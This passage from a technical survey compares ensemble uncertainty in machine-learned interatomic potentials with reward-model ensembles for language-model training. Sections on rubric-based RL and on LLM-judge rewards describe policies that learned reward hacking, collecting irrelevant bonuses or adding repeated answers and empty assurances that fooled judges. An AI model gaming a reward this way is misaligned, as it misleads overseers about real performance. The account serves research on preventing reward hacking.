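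The more responses the search samples, the more likely it is to find one like C. Suppose one in every 1,000 responses from the initial policy is like C. A sample of 32 responses then has about a 3% chance of containing at least one, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a sample of 12,500 is almost certain to contain one. The ensemble and its penalty are the same in each case, so a test with few candidates could make the penalty look like a complete solution.

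Reinforcement learning makes this worse, and the guarantees for best-of-$n$ selection don't cover it. After the policy produces C once and receives a high reward, training makes similar responses more likely, and they soon stop being rare. Meanwhile, the penalty makes responses like B less common, so the disagreement falls even though nobody has labelled either response.

### Searching for disagreement in order to label it

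Researchers who build potentials deliberately search for configurations like B, where the members disagree, and calculate the right answer with DFT.

Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, do this without running a simulation. They start from a known geometry and shift its atoms step by step to maximise

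$$e^{-\bar E(X)/k_BT}\,s_F^2(X),$$

where $\bar E$ is the committee's mean energy for geometry $X$ and $s_F^2$ is the variance of its predicted forces. The exponential factor steers the search away from unphysical geometries, which DP-GEN excludes with its upper limit. Neural networks are differentiable, so a computer can work out which small movement of each atom raises this quantity fastest. The resulting geometries go to the reference method, and a new committee trains on the enlarged dataset.

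The first test used an artificial energy surface with two valleys and starting data from only one of them. The first committee of five networks predicted a single valley, but its members disagreed with one another in the region of the missing one. The search went to that region, and after several rounds the committee reproduced both valleys and the barrier between them. Over more than 100 repetitions, committees trained on randomly shifted points had a median error two to three times as high as those trained on points from the search, although they had more data. Many of the random points had energies too high for any realistic simulation to reach.

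The next test was ammonia, whose nitrogen atom can pass through the plane of its three hydrogen atoms. The first committee was trained on 78 geometries near the stable shape and underestimated the energy barrier for this motion by about 1 kcal/mol (43 meV). After one round of search added 30 geometries, the error fell below 0.25 kcal/mol, even though nobody had added the reaction path by hand. None of the first committee's simulations remained physically sensible, but 83% did with the third committee, compared with 63% for a committee trained on random distortions. The published settings suggest that the third committee had about 60 added geometries and the random one 30, so part of this gap may come from the amount of data.

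Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues also tested alanine dipeptide, a small flexible molecule, by rotating two of its bonds towards high committee disagreement. They used a classical force field in place of DFT. Simulations with the seventh committee were stable for much longer than those with the first. However, the researchers had left search results with extremely high energies out of the training data because they interfered with training, and simulations that began near those geometries still failed.

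### Simulations with a bias towards disagreement

Another approach keeps the simulation but changes its forces. Kulichenko, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven dynamics for active learning of interatomic potentials*, add an artificial energy that is lower where the members disagree. In terms of the variance $s^2$ of the committee's energies and the number of atoms $N$, it is

$$E_{\text{bias}}=A\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2NB^2}\right)-1\right].$$

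The bias is zero when the members agree and approaches $-A$ when they disagree strongly, so the reward for extreme structures is limited. The constant $B$ determines how much disagreement it takes to approach $-A$. Schran and colleagues' stabilising term has the opposite effect, pushing the atoms back towards structures on which the members agree.

They tested it with eight networks on glycine, beginning with 125 structures near its most stable shape. Each round ran 16 simulations of up to 200 picoseconds, stopped each one when disagreement passed a threshold, and sent the last structure to DFT. After 15 to 20 rounds, ordinary simulations at 350 K almost never reached the threshold, while biased simulations at the same temperature still did. By the end, the biased simulations had collected 289 structures from a sparsely sampled high-energy region, compared with 105 from the ordinary ones.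 They also crossed a rotational barrier of 15 kcal/mol that the ordinary simulations never crossed.

Heating glycine to 1,000 K produced even more high-energy structures (394), but it left gaps around the stable shapes. The potential trained on the biased simulations did better than the others on data from a different sampling method. But on 50,000 ordinary structures from a 400 K simulation, its error was about 0.11 kcal/mol higher than that of the potential trained on unbiased 350 K data, although all errors on that test were below 0.3 kcal/mol. The search therefore made the potential slightly less accurate for simulations that stay near glycine's stable shapes.

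A second test used acetylacetone, in which a proton can jump between two oxygen atoms. The committee came from an existing potential not trained on bond-breaking reactions, and its members disagreed most when the proton was between the oxygens. In half a nanosecond at 350 K, the proton jumped 90 times with the bias and never without it. An unbiased simulation at 620 K produced 48 jumps but stretched the molecule's other bonds more than the biased one did. This shows that disagreement can guide a simulation toward a particular reaction. Kulichenko and colleagues did not retrain the potential on these structures, so the test doesn't show how much doing so would have improved it.

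Van der Oord and colleagues independently developed a simpler version, which they call hyperactive learning. The simulation follows

$$E_{\text{HAL}}=\bar E-\tau s,$$

with $\tau$ adjusted so that the bias force is typically 5% to 25% as strong as the ordinary forces. When the members' disagreement over a force becomes too large relative to the force itself, the simulation stops for a DFT calculation. For an alloy of aluminium and silicon, the method built a training set of only 88 configurations with 32 atoms each. The more detailed of the potentials fitted to this set accurately reproduced the alloy's melting temperature of 867 K, a value taken from a thermodynamic database.

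Their most direct evidence that disagreement is a sign of error comes from short chains of polyethylene glycol, a common polymer. They trained a potential on 750 configurations from simulations at 500 K, then used the biased simulation to find 200 more. The table gives the potential's typical energy errors and shows how they change after adding either configurations from hotter simulations or those found by the biased simulation to the training data.

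| Training data | Error on ordinary 500 K configurations (meV) | Error on searched configurations (meV) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 K | 49.2 | 310.9 |
| 500 K and 800 K | 48.8 | 311.9 |
| 500 K and searched | 41.6 | 47.8 (training error) |

The errors on the searched configurations were more than six times as large as usual, even though their energies were low. In most of them, the two ends of the chain had met and formed hydrogen bonds. This happens rarely, and heating did not make it common enough to help. Mehdi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between spread and error across millions of molecules. That is consistent with the search result, because a search finds configurations where the spread is largest, and there even a mediocre warning signal may be right most of the time. The 47.8 meV in the last row is less impressive, because the potential had trained on those same configurations.

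The bias mainly reduced simulation time rather than the number of DFT calculations. On an even shorter chain, with no bias or with a bias of up to 20%, the potentials needed 80 rounds of labelling before all 100 test simulations remained stable for a million steps. With the 20% bias, finding 80 configurations to label took about a tenth as many simulation steps as without a bias. At 25%, the method failed because the search reached unphysical high-energy configurations, and training on them made the potential worse even though their labels were correct.

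These searches still miss errors that the committee members share, because the bias force comes from the slope of the disagreement and disappears wherever the disagreement is flat. Kurniawan and colleagues found that in strongly compressed carbon, the disagreement fell as the error grew. The bias force would have pushed that crystal back towards smaller errors, and the search would have missed the largest ones.

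### Searching for low energy and checking the winner

A structure search can use disagreement without relying on it to find every error. Bisbo and Hammer (2019), in *Efficient global structure optimization with a machine learned surrogate model*, introduced a method called GOFEE that looks for the structure with the lowest value of

$$f(x)=\bar E(x)-\kappa\,s(x).$$

GOFEE's search criterion has the same form as the penalised reward, a mean minus a multiple of the spread. GOFEE searches for low energies, so subtracting the spread makes an uncertain structure more attractive. Subtracting it from a reward makes an uncertain response less attractive, because higher rewards are better. GOFEE can reasonably favour uncertain structures because it calculates the true energy of the one it picks before anyone relies on it.

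In each round, GOFEE distorts some of the best structures found so far, relaxes all the new candidates on $f$, and runs a quantum-mechanical calculation on the one with the lowest $f$. It then moves that structure's atoms slightly along the forces, runs a second calculation, adds both results to the training data, and refits the model. On a tin oxide surface, GOFEE needed about a hundredth as many calculations as an established evolutionary search. Bisbo and Hammer attribute most of the saving to relaxing structures with the fast model instead of DFT, so most of it is not evidence that using the spread helps.

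The evidence that the spread helps the search comes from varying $\kappa$. Bisbo and Hammer's follow-up, *Global optimization of atomistic structure enhanced by machine learning* (2020), reports 75 searches for each value on a titanium oxide surface, with a faster approximate quantum method as the reference. With $\kappa=1$, about 30% of searches found the best structure within 200 calculations, but many of the rest got stuck, and only about 70% had succeeded after 800. With values between 4 and 8, 90% had succeeded after 800. On a harder version of the problem, relaxing candidates on the mean energy alone did clearly worse, even though the spread still helped to choose the final candidate.

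Generating more candidates per round also helped GOFEE. With one candidate, only 10% of searches succeeded within 800 calculations. With 256, 90% succeeded in little more than 200. This is best-of-$n$ selection against a learned model, the same procedure that leads to overoptimisation with reward models. It helps here because each winner gets a correct label, which corrects the next model if the winner was a false minimum.

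In these two papers, GOFEE's spread came from a Gaussian process rather than a committee. A Gaussian process is a single statistical model whose uncertainty depends on how closely a structure resembles the training data, much like the similarity formula that Varga-Umbrich and colleagues used. The results therefore support combining prediction, uncertainty and labels, but provide little evidence about how well separately trained networks would do.

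Pitfield and colleagues later used GOFEE with an ensemble of Gaussian-process models trained on slightly different noisy copies of the data. Each search started from a foundation potential and learned a correction from DFT calculations along the way. They compared GOFEE with REX, which doesn't use the spread. REX runs ten searches at different temperatures, lets them exchange structures, and sends five randomly chosen structures at a time to DFT. For the largest silver sulphide cluster, REX found the best known structure in more than 80% of attempts within 48 hours, and GOFEE did so in one attempt out of 25. The methods explore so differently that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the spread.

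REX achieved this success rate with each of the three foundation potentials, although all three initially had a false minimum for that cluster. A search for low energy moves toward a false minimum, so structures near it are soon calculated with DFT, whether or not the models disagree there.

The same logic applies to the example with five reward models. Suppose a reliable judge labels whichever response has the highest mean plus one standard deviation, and each label corrects only that response. The values are 1 for A, 8 for B and 3 for C, so the judge rejects B, then C, and then confirms A. Labelling only where the members disagree would correct B and then stop, because A and C both have a spread of zero. The ensemble would then select C.

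### Training reward models on what a search finds

Since 2025, some researchers have built similar loops for reward models. They train a language model to write responses that one reward model scores high and another scores low. They then add these to the preference data as the rejected responses in new pairs and retrain the reward model. Other versions look for errors without using disagreement, for example by using the reward model's own scores to guide generation toward responses it misjudges.

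The first version assumes that the lower score is right, an assumption that a DFT calculation makes unnecessary. If one reward model correctly gives a good but unusual response a high score and the other gives it a low one, labelling the response as bad trains the first model to make the second one's mistake. Their disagreement then falls while their shared error grows. People could check a random sample of the new pairs to find out how often this happens. Responses like C don't appear in these pairs, because both models score them highly.

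How soon a policy would find such a response by itself also matters. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by building a known fault into the reward. One language-model judge scored each response against a list of criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had a particular irrelevant feature. The feature was certain words, a fixed output format, a phrase of blessing, or praise of the response itself. They trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions, with one feature per run.

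In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus. Its total reward then kept rising while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. This divergence began at step 68 in the earliest run and step 478 in the latest. In the three of these runs that used the instruction dataset, the policy learned to collect the bonus sooner when the feature had a stronger early association with good answers.

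| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds of the feature in good answers, relative to poor ones | Start of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

They measured the odds during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If a feature already tends to accompany good answers, training makes both more common, and the policy soon receives the bonus often enough to learn from it. Six runs are too few to establish this explanation firmly, but it is plausible. It would also apply to length and list format, the exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found, if these often accompany good answers.

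The experiment did not use an ensemble. If it had used five reward models that all added this bonus, their error would have been entirely shared, and the ensemble would have appeared to work well for the first few hundred steps of the self-praise run.

In the other two runs, the policy never discovered the bonus, which rewarded phrases of blessing in the instruction task and a fixed format in answers about health. The researchers think these features were too rare for the policy to find by chance in the time available. A search can miss a reward model's faults for the same reason, and a longer training run or a different starting policy may then find them.

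## Committees that share a pretrained network and committees that do not

Committee members should have as few errors in common as possible, but few researchers can afford to train several foundation potentials or large reward models from scratch. Many committees therefore use a single pretrained network for all members. Others combine models that different groups have already trained for their own purposes.

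### One network with many output heads

The members of a shallow ensemble share every layer of the network except the last. In *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, Kellner and Ceriotti (2024) build one by giving a neural-network potential 64 sets of last-layer weights, called heads. Each head makes its own prediction from the output of the shared layers. Running all 64 takes about as much extra computation as adding one hidden layer.

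Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers that the shared layers compute for a structure $x$, including a constant 1, and let $w_k$ be the weights of head $k$. Then

$$f_k(x)=w_k\cdot h(x),\qquad s^2(x)=h(x)^{\top}C\,h(x),$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. Training fixes $C$, so the spread depends on the structure only through $h(x)$. If the shared layers give an unfamiliar structure the same numbers as a familiar one, every head repeats its old prediction and the spread doesn't change.

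The heads also train differently from an ordinary committee, whose members each minimise their own error. Kellner and Ceriotti train all the heads together and, for the energy, minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\Delta^2}{s^2}+\ln(2\pi s^2)\right],$$

where $\Delta$ is the error of the heads' mean. For a given error, this quantity is smallest when $s$ equals the size of $\Delta$, so the heads learn to disagree by about as much as their mean is wrong. The spread becomes a learned prediction of the error. Unlike the spread of separately trained networks, it can cover errors that all the heads share, provided that similar errors occurred in the training data.

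Kellner and Ceriotti compared several designs on ten standard datasets from outside atomistic simulation. They scored the uncertainties on a scale where 100 means the stated uncertainty matches every error exactly, and 0 means it is no more useful than stating the same typical error for every input. The table gives average scores for committees of five on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Shared layers, trained on the spread | Separate networks, trained on the spread | Separate networks, ordinary training, spread rescaled afterwards |
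|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | −2.3 | −10.5 | −19.2 |
| Robot arm | 13.4 | 12.7 | −27.3 |
| Protein structure | 6.5 | 6.1 | −51.6 |
| Song release years | 23.6 | 22.9 | −16.8 |

Sharing the layers did no harm. The first two columns of scores differ only slightly, and the differences are within the variation between runs in the cases where Kellner and Ceriotti measured it. Training on the spread had a much larger effect, as ordinary committees scored below zero on most of the datasets even after rescaling. But the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, and a learned prediction of error should do well under those conditions.

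Vinchurkar, Abdelmaqsoud and Kitchin (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks with Shallow Ensembles*, tested the same design on unfamiliar structures. They gave SchNet, an established neural-network potential, 64 heads and trained it on small molecules containing only hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine. The variance was 0.09 for carbon tetrafluoride and 62 for carbon tetrachloride, which contains an element absent from the training data. It also rose with the length of carbon chains, from 0.08 for eight carbon atoms to 0.66 for 18.

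The warnings were much less reliable when the elements were familiar and only their arrangement was new. In one test, Vinchurkar and colleagues took a network pretrained on many kinds of surface and retrained only its heads on surfaces of metal alloys. When they stretched or compressed three of these alloys, the energy error grew but the uncertainty varied by only about 0.002 eV per atom. In another test, they trained a network further on ordered gold crystals and applied it to amorphous gold, whose atoms have no regular order. The errors were larger than for the crystals, but the average variance was slightly smaller. Replacing gold with silver raised the variance more than a thousandfold.

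Vinchurkar and colleagues suggest that atoms in amorphous gold often have surroundings much like those in a crystal. Similar surroundings produce similar values of $h$, and the heads receive no other input, so the formula would give a spread close to that for the crystal. A new element probably produces values of $h$ on which training never made the heads agree.

Researchers can also add heads to a foundation potential that has already been trained. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, 2026) trains small uncertainty models on the internal features of two such potentials, MACE-MP-0 and MACE-MPA-0, without changing the potentials themselves. Earlier work mostly trained such models on a few thousand structures from one field, but this paper uses MPtrj, the training database for MACE-MP-0,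 and in some runs adds a second database about seven times as large.

The spread of the heads' predictions had a rank correlation with the error of up to 0.64 on held-out MPtrj structures. Schmid and colleagues then tested the spread on the energies with which molecules attach to surfaces, using seven datasets and no labels from any of them. The highest correlation on a single dataset was 0.76. But with heads on MACE-MP-0 trained on MPtrj alone, the correlation was negative on four of the seven, so predictions with a larger spread tended to be more accurate. With MACE-MPA-0 and the larger training set, it was negative on only one.

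Switching to the better potential was enough to improve the heads' ranking, as expected if the shared layers limit how well the spread can track error. Calibration remained poor. Some of the uncertainty models averaged more than 0.35 on a miscalibration measure with a maximum of 0.5, compared with about 0.1 or less on familiar structures. Further training on labels from the hardest datasets made the correlations on those datasets positive. Pretraining an uncertainty model therefore gives a usable ranking on more kinds of structure, but researchers still need labels from the new task to know how large the errors are.

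### Heads, adapters and averaged weights in reward models

Ahmed and colleagues applied the same idea to reward models, with one shared network and a separate linear head for each member. They found that this performed about as well as a full ensemble and needed much less memory.

An ensemble of reward heads that share a pretrained network may contain very little variety. If the shared network is frozen, the Bradley–Terry loss is a convex function of a head's weights, so different random seeds can't lead to separate local minima. Heads that train for long enough on the same comparisons will normally make the same predictions about them. Their weights can still differ for features that never varied between the two responses of any training pair. Disagreement can therefore flag a response with a new feature, but it can't reveal that every head learned from the data to overrate a familiar one,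 such as length.

Low-rank adapters leave more room for variety. The developer freezes each large weight matrix $W$ of the pretrained network and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that member $k$ uses

$$W_k=W+B_kA_k.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 has only 65,536, about 0.4% as many, so five members need little more memory than one. Because adapters act inside the network, members can learn to represent the same text differently, unlike members that differ only in their heads on a frozen network. But training usually begins with $B_k=0$, so all members start with the same representation. An adapter ensemble is therefore a kind of finetune ensemble, and errors from pretraining remain in every member, as they did in the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested.

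A third design averages the members' weights and keeps only the resulting model. With linear heads on the same network, this gives exactly the mean of their predictions, since

$$\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i w_i\Big)\cdot h(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i w_i\cdot h(x).$$

In deeper networks, averaging the members' weights only approximates averaging their scores, and only if the members have stayed close enough together in training. The weight-averaged model takes no more computation to run than a single reward model, but it returns one score, so it provides no disagreement to penalise. This may be a small loss, because most of the ensembles' benefit in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments came from averaging.

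In their simulated-judge experiment, Fu and Xue compared their merged model with WARM, which averaged the weights of three reward models trained at different learning rates. Their model generally led to higher gold scores than WARM when training activated four or six of its specialised copies at a time. But merging did not always prevent overoptimisation. With six active copies, the gold score under the merged model reached a higher peak and then declined, while under the same model before merging it generally kept rising.

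### Combining finished potentials from different families

More than twenty foundation potentials are publicly available, with different architectures and partly different training data. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combined such potentials into a committee without retraining them. Earlier committees of foundation potentials that shared an architecture had systematically underestimated their errors.

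For each configuration, Liu and colleagues find the atom on which a model's force differs most from the committee's mean force, then combine these largest differences across the models:

$$U=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\Big[\max_j\lVert \mathbf F_j^{(k)}-\bar{\mathbf F}_j\rVert\Big]^2}.$$

Here $j$ runs over the atoms and $k$ over the models. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and are inversely proportional to each model's typical force error, so less accurate models contribute less.

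They ranked the available models by accuracy and added them one at a time, using more than a million test configurations from OMat24, a very large database of inorganic materials. With equal weights, the rank correlation between disagreement and force error peaked at 0.82 with six models. With unequal weights, it reached 0.87 with eleven models. On datasets other researchers had collected to build specialised potentials, it was 0.92 for metals and alloys, 0.88 for inorganic compounds and 0.82 for a mixed group that included catalysts and battery materials.

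These correlations are much higher than the 0.229 that Mehdi and colleagues found for a committee with a single architecture, but the test sets also differ. Errors across Liu and colleagues' three groups ranged from about $10^{-7}$ to $10^{6}$ eV/Å, and almost any sensible measure can separate a gentle vibration from two atoms that nearly overlap. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that the committee detects gross failures, but weaker evidence that it can rank two ordinary structures by error. In one alloy of tungsten, tantalum, chromium and vanadium, discarding fewer than 5% of the configurations reduced the typical force error from 10 to below 0.1 eV/Å. Carbon was an exception. Its disagreement and error were less closely related, and Kurniawan and colleagues' committees had also performed poorly on it.

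Disagreement was also roughly as large as the error, without rescaling. This is a clear improvement on Kahle and Zipoli's aluminium committee, whose errors were typically about ten times its spread, and is to be expected if models from different families share less of their error.

Orb, a single potential that estimates its own confidence, matched the committee's rank correlation of 0.87. However, Orb's force errors at the same confidence level could differ by a factor of 100, and some predictions with moderate confidence were wrong by more than 10 eV/Å. When Liu and colleagues kept only the most trusted predictions, the force error stayed below 0.06 eV/Å for about 80% of the configurations with the committee and about 40% with Orb. Part of this gap may come from the force predictions themselves, because the comparison used the committee's mean force for the committee and Orb's own force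 for Orb.

The most accurate single model here matched or beat the committee's mean at nearly every level of trust, probably because the less accurate members pulled the mean away from the right answer. Averaging did help with Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, perhaps because those models were about equally accurate.

Liu and colleagues therefore used the committee only to decide when to trust the best model. They trained a small tungsten potential on the best model's predictions where disagreement was low and on DFT labels where it was high. The potential was about as accurate as one trained entirely on DFT, though only 4% of its data had DFT labels.

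Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling an atomistic foundation model is all you need*, tested how many model families such a committee needs. They compared 128 versions of foundation potentials from 22 families on 2,000 DFT-labelled semiconductor structures and chose the most accurate as a "teacher" to supply training labels for smaller potentials. They then tested whether committee disagreement could identify the 10% of structures on which the teacher's errors were largest. When the committee contained the best model from each of four families, the 10% of structures with the highest disagreement included 62% of these high-error structures, compared with 10% expected from random selection. With all 22 families in the committee, the share fell to 35.5%.

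Adding variety therefore made the committee worse when the added models were inaccurate. Those models disagree with the others mostly because of their own errors, which are a poor guide to where the best model fails. The four most accurate versions, regardless of family, did about as well as the balanced four, so this experiment doesn't show that different families are necessary.

Zhou and colleagues used the first 2,000 structures to choose the committee's size, so the committee's results on other materials are a fairer test. For those materials, the committee identified 56% of the worst tenth of structures for copper and carbon, 42% for boron arsenide and gallium nitride, and 47% for silicon carbide and carbon. The researchers then replaced the teacher's labels with DFT labels for 10% of the training structures, chosen either by disagreement or at random, and trained small potentials on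 each set.

| Material | Reduction in force error on the worst 5% of training structures | Test error, random choice (meV/Å) | Test error, choice by disagreement (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper and carbon | 16.9% | 139.84 | 139.49 |
| Boron arsenide and gallium nitride | 10.7% | 43.38 | 41.03 |
| Silicon carbide and carbon | 11.5% | 499.20 | 497.51 |

Choosing structures by disagreement clearly helped on those that the teacher had labelled worst. On new structures, the gain was about 5% for one material and less than 1% for the other two. It did not consistently improve the physical properties the potentials were meant to predict, such as heat flow across an interface. The teacher was already accurate on most structures, so better labels left little to improve. Most studies of label-request loops lack this comparison with random selection. In this comparison, however, the structures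 were fixed in advance and the new labels did not guide any further simulation.

### Different architectures trained on the same data

The models in a committee of already trained potentials may have more in common than the number of architectures suggests, because many of them were trained on the same few databases. Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, compared fourteen foundation potentials on 1.45 million metal alloys from AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the potentials had been trained on. They measured errors in the formation energy, the energy of a compound relative to its pure elements.

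Six potentials trained mainly on OMat24 had average errors between 28 and 36 meV per atom, although their architectures ranged from attention networks to several kinds of graph network. Three potentials trained on older, smaller datasets had errors of 52, 63 and 127 meV per atom. MACE-MPA, also in this older group, had an error of only 33 meV per atom. It was the only one in the group trained on part of Alexandria, a database that agrees closely with AFLOW. On this evidence, the training data affected accuracy at least as much as the architecture did.

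Similar average errors don't prove that potentials trained on the same data make the same mistakes. Two models can both have an average error of 30 meV per atom and be wrong about different alloys. To find out whether they share errors, researchers have to compare the sign and size of the errors on each structure.

A better test is softening, a tendency to predict an energy surface that is too flat. A softened potential underestimates the energy needed to distort a crystal, create a surface or move an atom over a barrier. *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT* (2025) describes earlier work that consistently found softening in three foundation potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, across surfaces, defects, vibrations, ion migration barriers and other high-energy states.

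The three potentials err in the same direction despite their different architectures. CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 were both trained on MPtrj, and the original M3GNet was trained on related calculations. A likely explanation is that these data consist mostly of structures near their most stable arrangement, with few examples of how steeply the energy rises further away. CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 also led Pitfield and colleagues to the same false minimum for silver sulphide.

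Suppose an atom must cross a barrier of 0.50 eV, and softening leads three potentials to predict 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41 eV. The mean is too low by 0.10 eV, but the standard deviation is only 0.008 eV, about a twelfth of the error. If all three potentials underestimate every barrier by a similar percentage, a barrier twice as high has twice the error and twice the spread. Disagreement would then rank the barriers correctly by error, and DFT calculations on a few of them would show how much to multiply the standard deviation by to estimate the error. That multiplier would be far too large for stable structures, where softening hardly matters and the remaining errors differ more between models.

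Softening may be less serious in newer potentials. OMat24 consists of deliberately distorted structures, which should give a potential more training data on the steep parts of the energy surface, and *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT* reports unexpectedly high accuracy for defects in metals and random alloys. Chepkasov and colleagues still list softening among the faults that researchers correct by further training a foundation potential on data for the material they are studying. If all the members of a committee are soft, their disagreement is a poor guide to which structures are most needed for that training.

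### Language-model judges from different families

Mixing model families did not protect a language-model reward in an experiment from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026). Rentschler and Roberts trained a Qwen policy with 4 billion parameters on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They asked a language model whether each answer was correct, without showing it the true answer, and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward. At first, the policy served as its own judge, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly matching a policy that received the true answers.

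With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer many times and to add empty assurances that it was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards of four judges: the policy itself and three fixed models, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again found patterns of argument that led most of the judges to accept wrong answers.

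Averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious rule. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average reward is −1.16. If all four give it 50%, the average is −0.69. One very low probability therefore lowers the reward more than four middling ones, so the policy could not earn a high reward by raising only one judge's score. The result is strong evidence that models from different families can all overrate confident-sounding text. The test might have been stricter with four outside judges, since one member of this panel changed along with the policy. Rentschler and Roberts also did not try using the minimum score or penalizing disagreement.

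Showing the judge a few true answers worked much better than adding judges. With the policy as the only judge, accuracy stayed stable in the long run when the judge saw the correct answer in 10% of its evaluations, and declined only slightly when it saw the answer in 1%. An empty assurance scores poorly when the judge can see that the answer is wrong, and the logarithm makes the loss large even if such checks are rare. The true answers serve the same purpose as occasional DFT calculations in a simulation, but they require problems with known answers.

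### Errors that cancel in a comparison

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) directly measured how much error different language models share. He asked six models from four families to answer survey questions as a random person from a given country would, then compared their answers with real surveys on 60 questions in 12 countries. He counted an estimate as wrong if the models' mean missed the true percentage by more than ten points, and excluded cases that sampling noise left unclear.

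All six models shared 58% of the error variance. By the equal-variance formula, this gives an average correlation of about 0.5 between two models' errors. Results from the panel of judges that Afrin and Shihab tested imply a correlation of 0.56. The models and tasks differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both correlations are far too high for averaging to bring a large benefit.

Disagreement was a better warning of error in differences between countries than in percentages for a single country. For the percentage of people in one country who chose an answer, a wrong estimate had more disagreement than a correct one 71% of the time. For the difference between two countries, it did so 87% of the time. If every model overstates support for a policy by 15 points in both Japan and Kenya, both percentages are wrong, but the difference between them is right. About 65% of the shared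 error was constant across countries in this way, so it canceled out in the comparisons, and disagreement could reveal a larger share of the error that remained.

Zerhoudi confirmed this by estimating the constant part of the error from real answers in seven countries and subtracting it from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell by a third, from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The disagreement between the models did not change, because the correction moved all their answers by the same amount. Disagreement therefore could not reveal this part of the error, though it was easy to remove with a modest number of labels.

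Although the ranking was good, 63.7% of the comparisons with a clear verdict were wrong, and 54.8% of the rest were wrong after Zerhoudi removed the fifth with the most disagreement. Using one model per family gave about the same ranking as using all six, so a second model from the same family added little. Random variation in the models' repeated answers, pooled over all six, also predicted errors about as well as disagreement between the models. When measured in one model at a time, that variation predicted errors little better than chance for five of the six.

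Reward models are also used to compare responses, so an error that raises both scores equally does no harm. But the errors that policies exploit, such as a preference for length or confident assurances, raise one response's score more than the other's. These errors don't cancel, so comparison helps reward ensembles less than it helped these survey estimates.

### Reward models with opposite biases

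Combining different reward models worked better for images. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. They used nine public reward models to pick the best and worst of several candidate images for each prompt, then trained two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, to favour the better one. The reward models had strong and sometimes opposite biases. For example, HPSv2 scored bright, vivid and intricate images higher, while PickScore scored them lower. Yuan and colleagues traced these biases to differences in the reward models' training data.

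The table gives the average scores that GPT-4 awarded to the finished images on two test sets, BrushBench and EditBench.

| Source of the preferences | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX, BrushBench | FLUX, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

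PickScore was the best single reward model for BrushNet, whose images tend to be vivid already, and HPSv2 was the best for FLUX, whose images are plainer. The ensemble never beat the best single reward model on this measure, ranking second in three of the four columns and sixth in the other. But a developer who used it would not have needed to know in advance which reward model suited which inpainting model.

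Averaging works best when two models have opposite biases, because their errors are negatively correlated and partly cancel. Opposite biases are easier to find among reward models trained on different people's preferences than among those trained on one dataset. The training of the inpainting models was fairly mild, since it used preference pairs and did not involve a continued search for higher rewards. Even so, Yuan and colleagues later found that the simple ensemble led to reward hacking, which they reduced by calibrating the reward models against one another before combining them.

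## When the labels themselves are wrong

A model can reproduce its labels perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Let $t$ be the label that the reference method or the average annotator would give, and let $z$ be the value people actually care about, such as a measured density or the real quality of a response. The error of the committee's mean then has two parts:

$$\bar f-z=\underbrace{(\bar f-t)}_{\text{model gap}}+\underbrace{(t-z)}_{\text{label gap}}.$$

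More training data and larger networks can shrink the model gap, but not the label gap. Members trained on the same labels all share the full label gap, so it cannot be detected from their scores alone. As the members fit the labels better, their disagreement shrinks towards zero and their predictions reproduce the labels' mistakes more closely.

### Repeatable labels that differ from experiment

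No one knows the exact exchange–correlation functional, the formula for the part of the energy that comes from the electrons' quantum-mechanical effects on one another. DFT would be exact with it, but without it researchers choose among many approximate functionals. Once they have fixed the functional and the numerical settings, the label hardly depends on who runs the calculation or which program they use.

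Bosoni, Beal and colleagues (2023) compared two independent programs in *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations*, using PBE, a widely used functional. They calculated how energy changes with volume for 960 crystals, ten for each of the first 96 elements. The two programs' equilibrium volumes differed by less than 0.1% for 93% of the crystals, and by more than 0.3% for only five. *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (2016) had already tested programs on 71 crystals of pure elements and found that recent ones differ from each other about as much as high-precision experiments do.

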